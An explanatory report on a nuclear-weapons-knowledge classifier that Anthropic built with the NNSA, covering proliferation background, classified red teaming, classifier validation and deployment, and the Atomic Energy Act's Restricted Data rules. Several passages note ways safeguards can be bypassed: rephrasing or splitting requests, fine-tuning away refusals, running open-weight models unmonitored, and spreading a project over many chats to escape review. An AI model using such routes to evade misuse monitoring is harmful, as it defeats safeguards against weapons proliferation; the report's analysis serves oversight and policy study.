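# Nuclear weapons knowledge classifiers built with government partners

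## What a nuclear weapon takes, who guards the knowledge, and what a classifier does

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it had built a new classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. A classifier is an AI system that sorts text into categories. This one is meant to separate conversations that suggest work on a nuclear weapon from ordinary talk about reactors, medicine or policy. Whether a chatbot filter can make a nuclear weapon harder to get depends on what getting one requires and how much of that a chatbot could supply.

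### The stages of a weapons effort

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Anyone who wants one must produce, buy or steal the material. They also need a design, the ability to manufacture a working device from that design, and a way to deliver it to a target.

Analysts often use the word "weaponization" to cover both design and manufacture. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, divides Iran's programme into fissile material production and weaponization and gives a time estimate for each. American intelligence agencies assumed that Iran could pursue both at once. A country can also be far along in one but not the other. Before the airstrikes of June 2025, Iran had a large stock of enriched uranium, but reports from the International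 Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, indicated that it had no viable weapon design.

A language model can provide text but not uranium. Designing a nuclear weapon takes knowledge, and so do producing the fissile material and manufacturing the weapon, which both take considerable industrial skill. Some of that skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and rarely write it down, so a model that learns from text mostly can't acquire it.

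A state nuclear weapons programme is an industry, and terrorist groups have nothing comparable. The American weapons complex employs more than 57,000 people, down from more than 115,000 at the end of the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). In the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study that Congress requested, an expert committee concluded that states control almost all nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise. A terrorist group would therefore need a state's complicity, a lapse in a state's controls, or the collapse of the state itself. The committee did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon, but it thought the number of groups with a motive was probably growing.

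Such a group might try to build an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb made with stolen or diverted material. The National Academies expect that it would be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable explosive yield, but could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a major city.

People who study AI misuse use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a person gains from a model, beyond what they could do with, say, a search engine and a university library. An established nuclear state has its own weapons physicists and probably has little to gain from a public chatbot. A state starting a weapons programme may gain more. A small group with few experts could in theory gain the most, but it is also the least able to get the fissile material.

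### Nuclear weapons and radiological devices

A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind, the dirty bomb, spreads it with conventional explosives. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, a nuclear bomb's explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. Most radiological devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill, and the explosive would do more harm than the radiation. The main damage would be fear, contaminated property and cleanup costs.

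The ingredients of a dirty bomb are also much easier to find than those of a nuclear weapon. Hospitals, factories and construction sites all use radioactive sources, although the Commission notes that the vast majority would be useless in a dirty bomb. Because the ingredients are easier to get and the technical knowledge required is much lower, the National Academies consider a dirty bomb a more likely terrorist weapon than a nuclear one. A partial precedent came in 1995, when the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a small explosive package with radioactive cesium in a Moscow park, and the authorities dug it up.

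Policy writing, such as the Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs*, usually groups nuclear weapons and dirty bombs under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). AI developers also use the abbreviation. It is convenient, but it covers both a weapon that can contaminate a city block and one that can destroy a city, and a safeguard against one may do little against the other. Anthropic describes its classifier in terms of nuclear weapons development and does not mention radiological devices.

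### The NNSA and the national laboratories

Congress established the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. The NNSA says it designs and delivers the nuclear stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons, prepares for nuclear emergencies, and provides the reactors that power Navy ships. Its work against proliferation covers knowledge as well as materials, and chatbots fall most obviously under this part of its mission.

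Most of the agency's money goes to warheads. Congress appropriated $25.4 billion to the agency for the 2026 fiscal year, including $20.4 billion for weapons activities and about $2.4 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The Defense Department is responsible for the missiles, aircraft and submarines that would carry the warheads.

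The NNSA has only about 2,000 federal employees, apart from its naval reactor and secure transport staff. Most of the technical expertise is in three national laboratories, which contractors run for the government. Los Alamos in New Mexico, founded in 1943, and Lawrence Livermore in California, founded in 1952, designed the nuclear part of every American weapon. Sandia, with sites in both states, developed the non-nuclear components and fitted the warheads to their delivery vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic writes that it worked with the NNSA "and DOE national laboratories". These three laboratories matter most because their scientists can tell which of the many public statements about nuclear weapons are correct.

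### Why a company cannot test for this risk alone

Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour by red teaming, which means trying to make a model do what it should not. For many harms, a company's own staff can do this. They ask the model for help with a fraud or malicious software, then judge whether its answer would have worked.

Judging the answers is the hard part of testing for nuclear weapons knowledge. A fluent but wrong answer is harmless, or might even set back someone who relied on it, while a short answer with one correct and little-known detail could be serious. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can't tell these apart, and US law keeps many of the right answers secret as Restricted Data. This secrecy also makes it hard to write good questions, because the tester has to know which technical problems are the sensitive ones. A company could hire former weapons scientists,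 but they are still bound to secrecy and could not simply write down what they know for a team without security clearances.

Anthropic says it turned to the NNSA because of this sensitivity. The agency began red teaming Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government needed to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks.

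Moving the test behind a security clearance limits what the public can learn from it. Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, so the public does not know whether Claude ever produced anything that worried the testers.

### How a language model learns, and where a classifier fits

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text and other data from across the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, usually by predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake to reduce the error. What the network learns is spread across its weights rather than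 stored as documents that someone could search for secrets, and the model can combine material from many sources into an answer that appears in none of them.

Developers can remove dangerous documents before training starts. In post-training, the stage after pre-training, they reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so developers combine several safeguards.

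A classifier is one of those layers. It is usually separate from the model, and it reads the user's messages, the model's answers, or both, and labels them. Anthropic compares its own to an email spam filter. Most classifiers give each text a score, and their operators choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms.

The developer decides separately what to do when a classifier flags a message or an answer. It can block the text immediately, or it can monitor, which means letting the conversation continue, sending the flagged text to people or another AI system for review, and possibly closing the account later. Blocking can keep the information from the user, but a false alarm stops someone with a legitimate question, such as a nuclear engineering student. With monitoring, a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's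 time, but a user with bad intentions may already have the answer before the review.

Anthropic wrote that it was "monitoring a percentage of Claude traffic" with the nuclear classifier, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Reactors are among the subjects that it wants the classifier to let through. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) instead reported that the tool could "block" concerning conversations, and gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example.

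Either approach works only where the developer can see the conversation. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the classifier.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

A classifier can err by missing a concerning conversation or by flagging a benign one. Its detection rate is the share of concerning conversations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign conversations it flags.

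Suppose that users hold 10,020 conversations on nuclear subjects in a week, and that 20 of them are concerning. The classifier flags 18 of the 20, a detection rate of 90%, and 100 of the 10,000 benign conversations, a false positive rate of 1%. Even at these rates, a reviewer who opens all 118 flagged conversations will find that only 18, about 15%, are concerning, because benign conversations are so much more common. Overall accuracy is even less informative than these two rates, since a classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.8% of the conversations correctly.

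False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the classifier's 5.2% error in testing as benign conversations labelled harmful. Axios then corrected the story to say that the 5.2% were harmful conversations labelled benign.

### The positions

Anthropic believes developers and governments should build such safeguards together, since the government has the nuclear expertise and the companies know how to build the classifiers. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, so that others could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

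Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, thinks the exercise is closer to "security theater". Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal any and the classifier has nothing to protect. The journalist Matthew Gault reported her objection in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025).

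Another doubt about classifiers comes from what it takes to build a bomb. The National Academies found that the most significant barrier to an improvised nuclear device is still getting enough fissile material. They also found no lack of public information on such devices, though some of it is of doubtful accuracy. On this view, securing stores of uranium and plutonium matters far more than restricting what a chatbot might write.

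Finally, *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, raises the possibility that a model's output could fall under the Atomic Energy Act, the statute behind Restricted Data. Its precedent is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to the post, the government then classified his work. The case poses a problem for Khlaaf's objection. If a student could arrive at something secret from public sources alone, a model that learned only from public text might too.

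## The case for the partnership: how Anthropic and the NNSA built a nuclear classifier

Supporters of the partnership argue that Anthropic needs the government's weapons experts to tell it when a model's explanation of nuclear technology becomes dangerous. This argument does not depend on Claude holding any nuclear secrets. Anthropic points out that nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that the physics behind a power reactor can also serve a weapons programme. A model that gets better at explaining reactors will tend to get better at explaining weapons too.

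Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, gave roughly this reason when the company made the work public in November 2024. Favaro told Axios that American industry leads in developing frontier models, while the federal government has the "unique expertise" to evaluate them for certain national security risks. Wendin Smith of the NNSA made the same argument, describing the agency's expertise as "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

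Expertise also affects how much a safeguard lets through. Anthropic argues that an overcautious system might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework, while a permissive one could help someone build a weapon. A company that can't tell which details are dangerous would probably have to treat most nuclear questions as suspect. If the NNSA can identify those details, the company can allow the other questions. This argument holds even if a chatbot is very unlikely to help anyone build a bomb.

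Both partners also had other reasons to work together. The NNSA wants to use AI in its own work. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page on the department's national security work, AI is already speeding up simulations of the warhead stockpile and might shorten the time needed to field a new weapon. Anthropic wanted government customers. A week before the November disclosure, it launched a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the data analytics company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Testing Claude's nuclear knowledge in a Top Secret system also demonstrates that Claude can run in one. Neither partner is therefore a neutral judge of how well the project worked, though these other motives don't undermine the safety argument.

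### The memorandum of October 2024

President Biden gave the NNSA a formal mandate for this kind of testing about six months after the agency started testing Claude. The mandate is in a national security memorandum from the White House (2024), which divides the testing of frontier models among several agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the main point of contact for AI companies and would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Nuclear risk was the exception, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE" (the Department of Energy).

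Biden gave the department 120 days, until late February 2025, to act on this, mainly through the NNSA. Under the memorandum, the department "shall seek to develop the capability to perform rapid systematic testing" of how far AI models could "generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks". The wording is slightly weaker than in the parallel order on cyber threats, under which the National Security Agency "shall develop" such a capability.

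The tests would be both classified and unclassified, and the classified ones could use Restricted Data. Biden also asked for automated tests that the NNSA would update regularly, an interface for human red teamers, and the technical and legal means to move models quickly and securely into government facilities. Secure transfer matters because a company's model is a valuable trade secret, and the developer has to trust the government with it. The government also has to trust the developer with anything it reveals about the results.

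The department had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model at the right classification level. Testers would examine the model as it was and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), which can reveal abilities that the model's usual refusals hide.

The department had to report to the President, through the national security adviser, within 270 days and every year after that. It had to summarise the findings, assess whether the testing methods were adequate, and identify any fixes needed. These could include steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, so the White House already took seriously the possibility that a model's output could raise a secrecy problem.

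These instructions cover only testing. They do not require any company to hand over a model, and they do not mention a classifier. Anthropic and the NNSA went beyond the memorandum by building one.

### From the first tests to the announcement

Anthropic has given two starting dates for the partnership. In its posts and to Axios, it said the work began in April 2024. In its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, it dates a "formal partnership" with the NNSA from February 2024. In an early 2025 post about a Department of Energy event, Anthropic wrote that it worked with the NNSA and the national laboratories in April 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. The two dates therefore probably refer to different events, most likely an agreement in February and the first tests in April.

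The first model the NNSA tested was Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic prepared it for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. The model had to run inside a system that the government had cleared for classified work, because a weapons scientist's questions can themselves be secret. They show which problems the scientist considers important.

Anthropic disclosed the project in November 2024, describing it as a pilot that would run through February 2025. The NNSA would use the remaining months to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June, so at least some of that testing took place months after the public had started using the model. The memorandum's 30-day limit would shorten this delay, but the 30 days start only when the NNSA receives a model, which may be well after its release. Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's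 findings but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

Axios noted in November 2024 that it was unclear whether such testing partnerships would continue under Donald Trump. This one continued at least through the following summer. Anthropic wrote that the partners began to develop safeguards together after a year of red teaming, which puts the start of that work at around spring 2025. Anthropic mentioned the "co-development of targeted safety measures" with the NNSA in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and announced the classifier on 21 August.

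### How the two sides built it

Neither partner could show the other its most useful material. The NNSA could not share the results of its classified tests, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of Claude users, whose conversations would show how people actually ask about nuclear subjects. Anthropic considers this gap between a security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work.

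The NNSA first drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may concern weapons development, based on what it had learned from red teaming. The list is "controlled but not classified", in the words of Gault's article, so the NNSA could give it to Anthropic's team and can limit who receives it without requiring a security clearance. A classified list would have been of little use, because Anthropic's ordinary engineers could not have read it and software built from it could hardly have run on commercial servers.

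This choice also limits the classifier. If the list contains nothing classified, the classifier can't check Claude's answers against classified facts. It can detect that a conversation is heading in a worrying direction, but it probably can't determine whether a technical answer is correct.

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time. The company has given few details of the technique. Developers commonly build such a tool either by writing the criteria into the instructions of an existing language model, which then scores each conversation, or by training a model on many labelled examples. Written criteria are easier to revise, but a small trained model is usually cheaper to run on millions of conversations.

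To check the classifier, Anthropic needed conversations with known labels. It took example prompts from the NNSA and generated synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign, instead of collecting them from users. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300 and that, according to a company spokesperson, Anthropic generated them to protect privacy. Using synthetic prompts also solved the NNSA's problem, since the agency had to share only examples it was willing to release.

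Axios reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. Anthropic mentions them only as a test set. The difference matters because a classifier usually scores better on examples that resemble its training data than on unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The project again needed the agency's expertise here, since an Anthropic employee might not know which questions were sensitive. Anthropic then revised its approach based on the NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle. In the preliminary test Anthropic published, the classifier caught about 95% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones.

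The resulting division of information looks like this:

| Material | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified weapons information | Has it | Does not receive it |
| Results of the NNSA's model evaluations | Has them in full | Receives high-level metrics and guidance |
| List of risk indicators | Wrote it | Has it |
| Synthetic prompts and classifier scores | Checks them | Produces them |
| Real user conversations | Not part of the validation | Has them |

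The arrangement is a sensible answer to a hard problem, and other companies could probably copy it. Its weak point, in the last row, is that the NNSA confirmed the labels of invented conversations, so it has vouched for the classifier only on those. When the classifier flags a real conversation, Anthropic has to decide whether the flag is right, even though it went to the NNSA because it lacked the expertise to make such judgements alone.

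### What happened on real traffic

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. The company reported that the classifier worked well on this traffic, but that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones.

Its main example is a set of false alarms. The classifier flagged some conversations that were only about recent events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons back in the news. Anthropic did not name the events, but the timing fits the airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. If those were the events, the classifier was running on live conversations within a few months of the start of joint development.

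The false alarms are understandable because someone who wants to know how close Iran is to a bomb may ask the same questions about enrichment, warhead design and the time each would take as someone with worse intentions. Anthropic, however, described the test prompts as clear examples of either harmless or harmful questions.

Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step that it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. An exchange about enrichment that may look suspicious on its own looks much less so next to many others about the same headlines. Anthropic found that with this context the review correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

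The second step receives only conversations that the classifier has already flagged, though, so it can clear an innocent user but can't find a dangerous conversation that the classifier missed. If someone spread a project over many harmless-looking chats, those chats might never reach the second step.

The Middle East conversations were also easy for people to judge, because recognising a discussion of the news doesn't require a security clearance. A long technical conversation with a user who might be a reactor engineer would be much harder to judge. Anthropic's published account doesn't describe a procedure for passing such a conversation to the NNSA.

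Anthropic also describes an accidental test of whether the classifier catches what it should. Some of its red teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, were doing routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than another round of synthetic prompts because the red teamers hadn't written theirs with this classifier in mind. It shows that the classifier works in the live system and can catch open attempts to misuse Claude. Anthropic did not say how many such prompts there were or how many the classifier missed. It also gave no example of the classifier catching a real user with bad intentions, which may just mean that such users are very rare.

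### Flagging, not blocking

Semafor reported that the classifier can block conversations, as did a trade journalist, Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool to flag potential nuclear weapons misuse*. Salem added that blocking would withhold information useful for a dirty bomb. FedScoop described the classifier only as a detection tool.

Anthropic's own account supports FedScoop. Its detailed post on the classifier describes identifying, flagging and monitoring conversations, but never mentions blocking them. The deployment also suggests monitoring, since blocking on only a percentage of traffic would be a poor barrier when a user whose question was stopped could try again. Reviewing several flagged conversations together also suits monitoring better than blocking, which has to be decided before Claude's next answer.

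On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its models' safety tests, Anthropic (2026) does describe its filters for chemical and biological weapons as designed to "detect and block" attempts to get help. If the nuclear classifier had also blocked such attempts in August 2025, the company would have had good reason to say so.

As Anthropic announced it, the classifier therefore probably flags conversations for review without blocking them. Claude may still refuse a dangerous request because of its training, and Anthropic may act against an account later, but the classifier does neither. Anthropic could have added blocking since the announcement. Salem's report also mentions a dirty bomb, which Anthropic's description of the classifier does not cover, although the NNSA's evaluations of Claude do cover radiological risks.

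### What the system cards report

Anthropic's system cards describe how it tested a model before release, and they can be very detailed about biological weapons. The May 2025 card describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. An outside expert can dispute the trial's design or the meaning of the scores.

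The same card has a single paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic runs no evaluations of its own for these risks and relies on the NNSA. It does not publish the results, though it writes that they inform the safeguards the two develop together. The NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic to protect sensitive nuclear information. The paragraph appears almost word for word nine months later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, after the company had built and deployed the classifier.

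This secrecy affects Anthropic's own decisions as well as public knowledge. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to dangerous abilities, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level of safeguards applied. For the nuclear part of that decision, they presumably had the NNSA's summary but not the underlying answers. They could act on a warning from the agency, but they would find it hard to check either a warning or a reassurance.

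More recent system cards may contain even less than the single paragraph in the earlier cards. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, lists chemical and biological evaluations but no section on nuclear risk. The missing heading doesn't show that the NNSA has stopped testing Claude.

### The hope for a voluntary standard

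A safeguard on Claude alone would have limited value, since a user worried about monitoring could switch to another chatbot. Anthropic therefore presented the classifier as a "blueprint" that any AI developer could use with the NNSA, and planned to share it through the Frontier Model Forum. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Anthropic also thought that the same kind of partnership could work in other areas of national security.

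Supporters see it as an advantage that the partnership was voluntary. Anthropic and the NNSA went from red teaming to a working classifier in well under two years, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The partnership did not require the government to publish its list of indicators or Anthropic to give the government access to users' conversations. Anthropic also hoped to learn from other companies that had tried different approaches.

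The method should be easy for other companies to copy, but the NNSA's part in it may be harder to repeat. Every company that followed the blueprint in full would need the indicator list. It would also need weapons experts, who have other work to do, to review and comment on its test results, possibly several times. The agency must also be willing and able to deal with each company, which a voluntary arrangement can't guarantee. By early March 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, as Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

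## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret

The NNSA could give Anthropic its list of risk indicators because the list contained nothing classified. The Atomic Energy Act determines which nuclear weapons information is classified, and it works differently from the rest of American secrecy law. On the usual reading of the Act, a fact about bomb design is secret even if no official has ever seen it and the person who worked it out has never had any connection to the government.

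### The definition of Restricted Data

The Act defines Restricted Data in section 2014(y) of title 42, and the Department of Energy repeats the definition in its own rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

- The "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". Utilization covers matters such as where the weapons are and how well they perform.
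- The "production of special nuclear material", a legal term that mostly means plutonium and enriched uranium.
- The "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy". Taken literally, this covers every nuclear power station.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Without this exception, it would cover much of a university course in reactor engineering. Such courses can be taught freely largely because officials declassified the material long ago.

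The rules also list subjects that officials should presume to be open or secret. Basic science, civilian power reactors, uranium ore and general descriptions of nuclear material production are on the open list. The secret list includes detailed designs of nuclear explosives (even retired ones), the vulnerabilities of American weapons, and details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material. Most of the civilian fuel cycle is open, but uranium enrichment technology is not, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Officials can depart from these presumptions for a particular fact.

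### Secret without an official decision

Most other American secrets fall under an executive order, in which the President sets out what officials may classify. Under this order, information becomes secret when an authorised official decides that it needs protection. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and much of it becomes public automatically after a set time.

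None of this applies to Restricted Data. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information meeting the definition is Restricted Data "from the moment of its origination". Specialists call such information "born classified" or "born secret". On this view, officials can release Restricted Data but cannot make information Restricted Data. The Act doesn't contain the phrase "born secret" or say that Restricted Data is classified. Quist infers from its provisions on declassification that it is.

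Restricted Data does not have to belong to the government. A physicist working alone at home could produce some. The Act does not forbid this, but it limits whom the physicist can tell, and Quist notes that someone without a clearance might have no right to keep their own work.

The department's rules, which date from 1998, soften the doctrine. They presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification has reviewed it. The director considers, among other things, whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group to build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from its release. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify it. If a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or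 Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details.

These rules are hard to reconcile with the doctrine. If information is secret from the start, officials can decide only whether to release it. Quist raised this problem with the 1998 version and doubted that the Act gives officials so much discretion. This matters to private authors because it is unclear whether an unreviewed idea is already secret or becomes secret only when the Secretary signs an order. The Secretary first signed such an order under these rules in June 2001, for privately generated information about a laser process for separating isotopes.

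The rules could also lapse, though the Act itself would stay in force. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made them expire after five years unless the department extended them. The department withdrew that measure in July 2026 after objections but left a matching proposal in place, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

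### How Congress arrived at this system

Physicists were keeping nuclear research secret before the government asked them to. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results on uranium fission. The first attempts failed, but by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication. One of the papers the committee withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

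After the war, Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law would have left basic science open and restricted only the related technical information. Congress found the two too hard to separate. In early 1946 it also learned of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The Act it passed that August restricted nearly all information about atomic energy.

Congress replaced that law in 1954, when companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new Act kept the automatic secrecy and added weapon "design" to the definition, which had mentioned only manufacture and use. But it made information easier to release. Under the 1946 Act, officials could declassify data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the country's defence and security. The 1954 Act lets them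 declassify data if publication would not create "undue risk", so they can accept a small danger for a large benefit. Both Acts gave these powers to the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress later abolished it, and these powers passed to the Department of Energy.

### Formerly Restricted Data and declassification

The 1954 Act also allowed officials to move some information into a new category, which they later named Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, the information is still classified. According to the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data*, the category holds information that the Energy and Defense departments have jointly judged to concern mainly the military use of nuclear weapons. The military can protect it like other defence secrets, and its personnel can see it with their ordinary clearances. The limits on sharing Restricted Data with other countries still apply.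 A similar procedure lets intelligence agencies handle information about foreign nuclear programmes.

For decades the Department of Energy could not move information from Formerly Restricted Data back to Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reports that Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress in August 2011 to change this, arguing that some weapon design information in Formerly Restricted Data needed stronger protection. The Federation wanted to abolish that category and treat its contents like other national security secrets.

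Congress has since given the department the power Chu asked for. Under section 2162 of the U.S. Code, the department can restore weapon design information to the Restricted Data category if the Defense Department agrees that the reason for moving it out of that category no longer applies or has weakened, that Restricted Data status would protect it better, and that the change is in the interest of national security.

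Declassification, which makes information public, is a separate step. The same section requires the department to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and release whatever it can without undue risk. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any dispute. Officials work from classification guides, which set out which facts are secret. The department reviews the guides at least every five years. Any member of the public can propose that it declassify something.

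Leaked information remains classified, but the department will consider releasing it if the disclosure is authoritative enough. Until then, people with access to Restricted Data may not comment on whether a published claim is accurate or classified, because readers could learn from an expert's comment which of many claims to believe.

### Offences and injunctions

The main criminal offences are in sections 2274 to 2277 of the U.S. Code. They differ mainly in what a person must have intended or known.

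| Section | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that the data will be used to do either | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
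| 2276 | Stealing, altering or destroying certain items that contain Restricted Data | Same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
| 2277 | Disclosure by current or former officials, military personnel, contractors or licensees | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data are restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

Section 2277 does not require a wish to do harm, but it applies mainly to insiders. Section 2274(b) is the most likely to affect a journalist or an independent researcher. Such a person may not want to help a foreign government but still have reason to believe that publication would do so. Obtaining the information lawfully is no defence, because the offence applies to anyone who has it "lawfully or unlawfully".

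The government can also act before a disclosure. Under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction forbidding the disclosure when the department judges that someone is about to violate the Act. Lawyers call an order that stops publication in advance a prior restraint, and American courts are much more reluctant to allow one than to punish a publisher afterwards.

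### The *Progressive* case

The government has gone to court only once to stop a private person from publishing Restricted Data. In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and relied on public sources and interviews. The article was meant to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of a debate that concerned them.

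On 27 February the magazine's managing editor sent a copy of the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data. Its officials met the editors on 2 March and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so the rest could be published. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that Erwin Knoll, the editor, was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could have uncovered such an important secret. The magazine refused the offer, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day.

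The defendants said that everything in the article was already public. The government replied that some of it had never appeared before, and that the rest was dangerous because Morland had combined ideas that no one had published together. It claimed the right to censor information from public sources if collecting and synthesising it created a grave enough threat. To support its case, it submitted a statement from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics who had worked on the first atomic bombs. Bethe did not believe that anyone outside the government programmes knew the concepts that the article described.

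On 26 March, Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would last until a full trial. He gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and not public. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise the relevant public facts and fit them together.

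Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from "blind alleys". Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb then, 26 years after the first American one. He also reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the article, the magazine would lose an important right that a later court could restore, but if he wrongly allowed it, he might help cause a nuclear war, which no court could undo.

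The defendants relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the Vietnam documents were historical, the government had shown little danger in their release beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had forbidden their publication. He reluctantly concluded that this was one of the very rare cases in which the Constitution allows a prior restraint. Before issuing the order, he had offered to appoint a panel of weapons scientists, journalists and a lawyer to mediate, but the parties did not settle.

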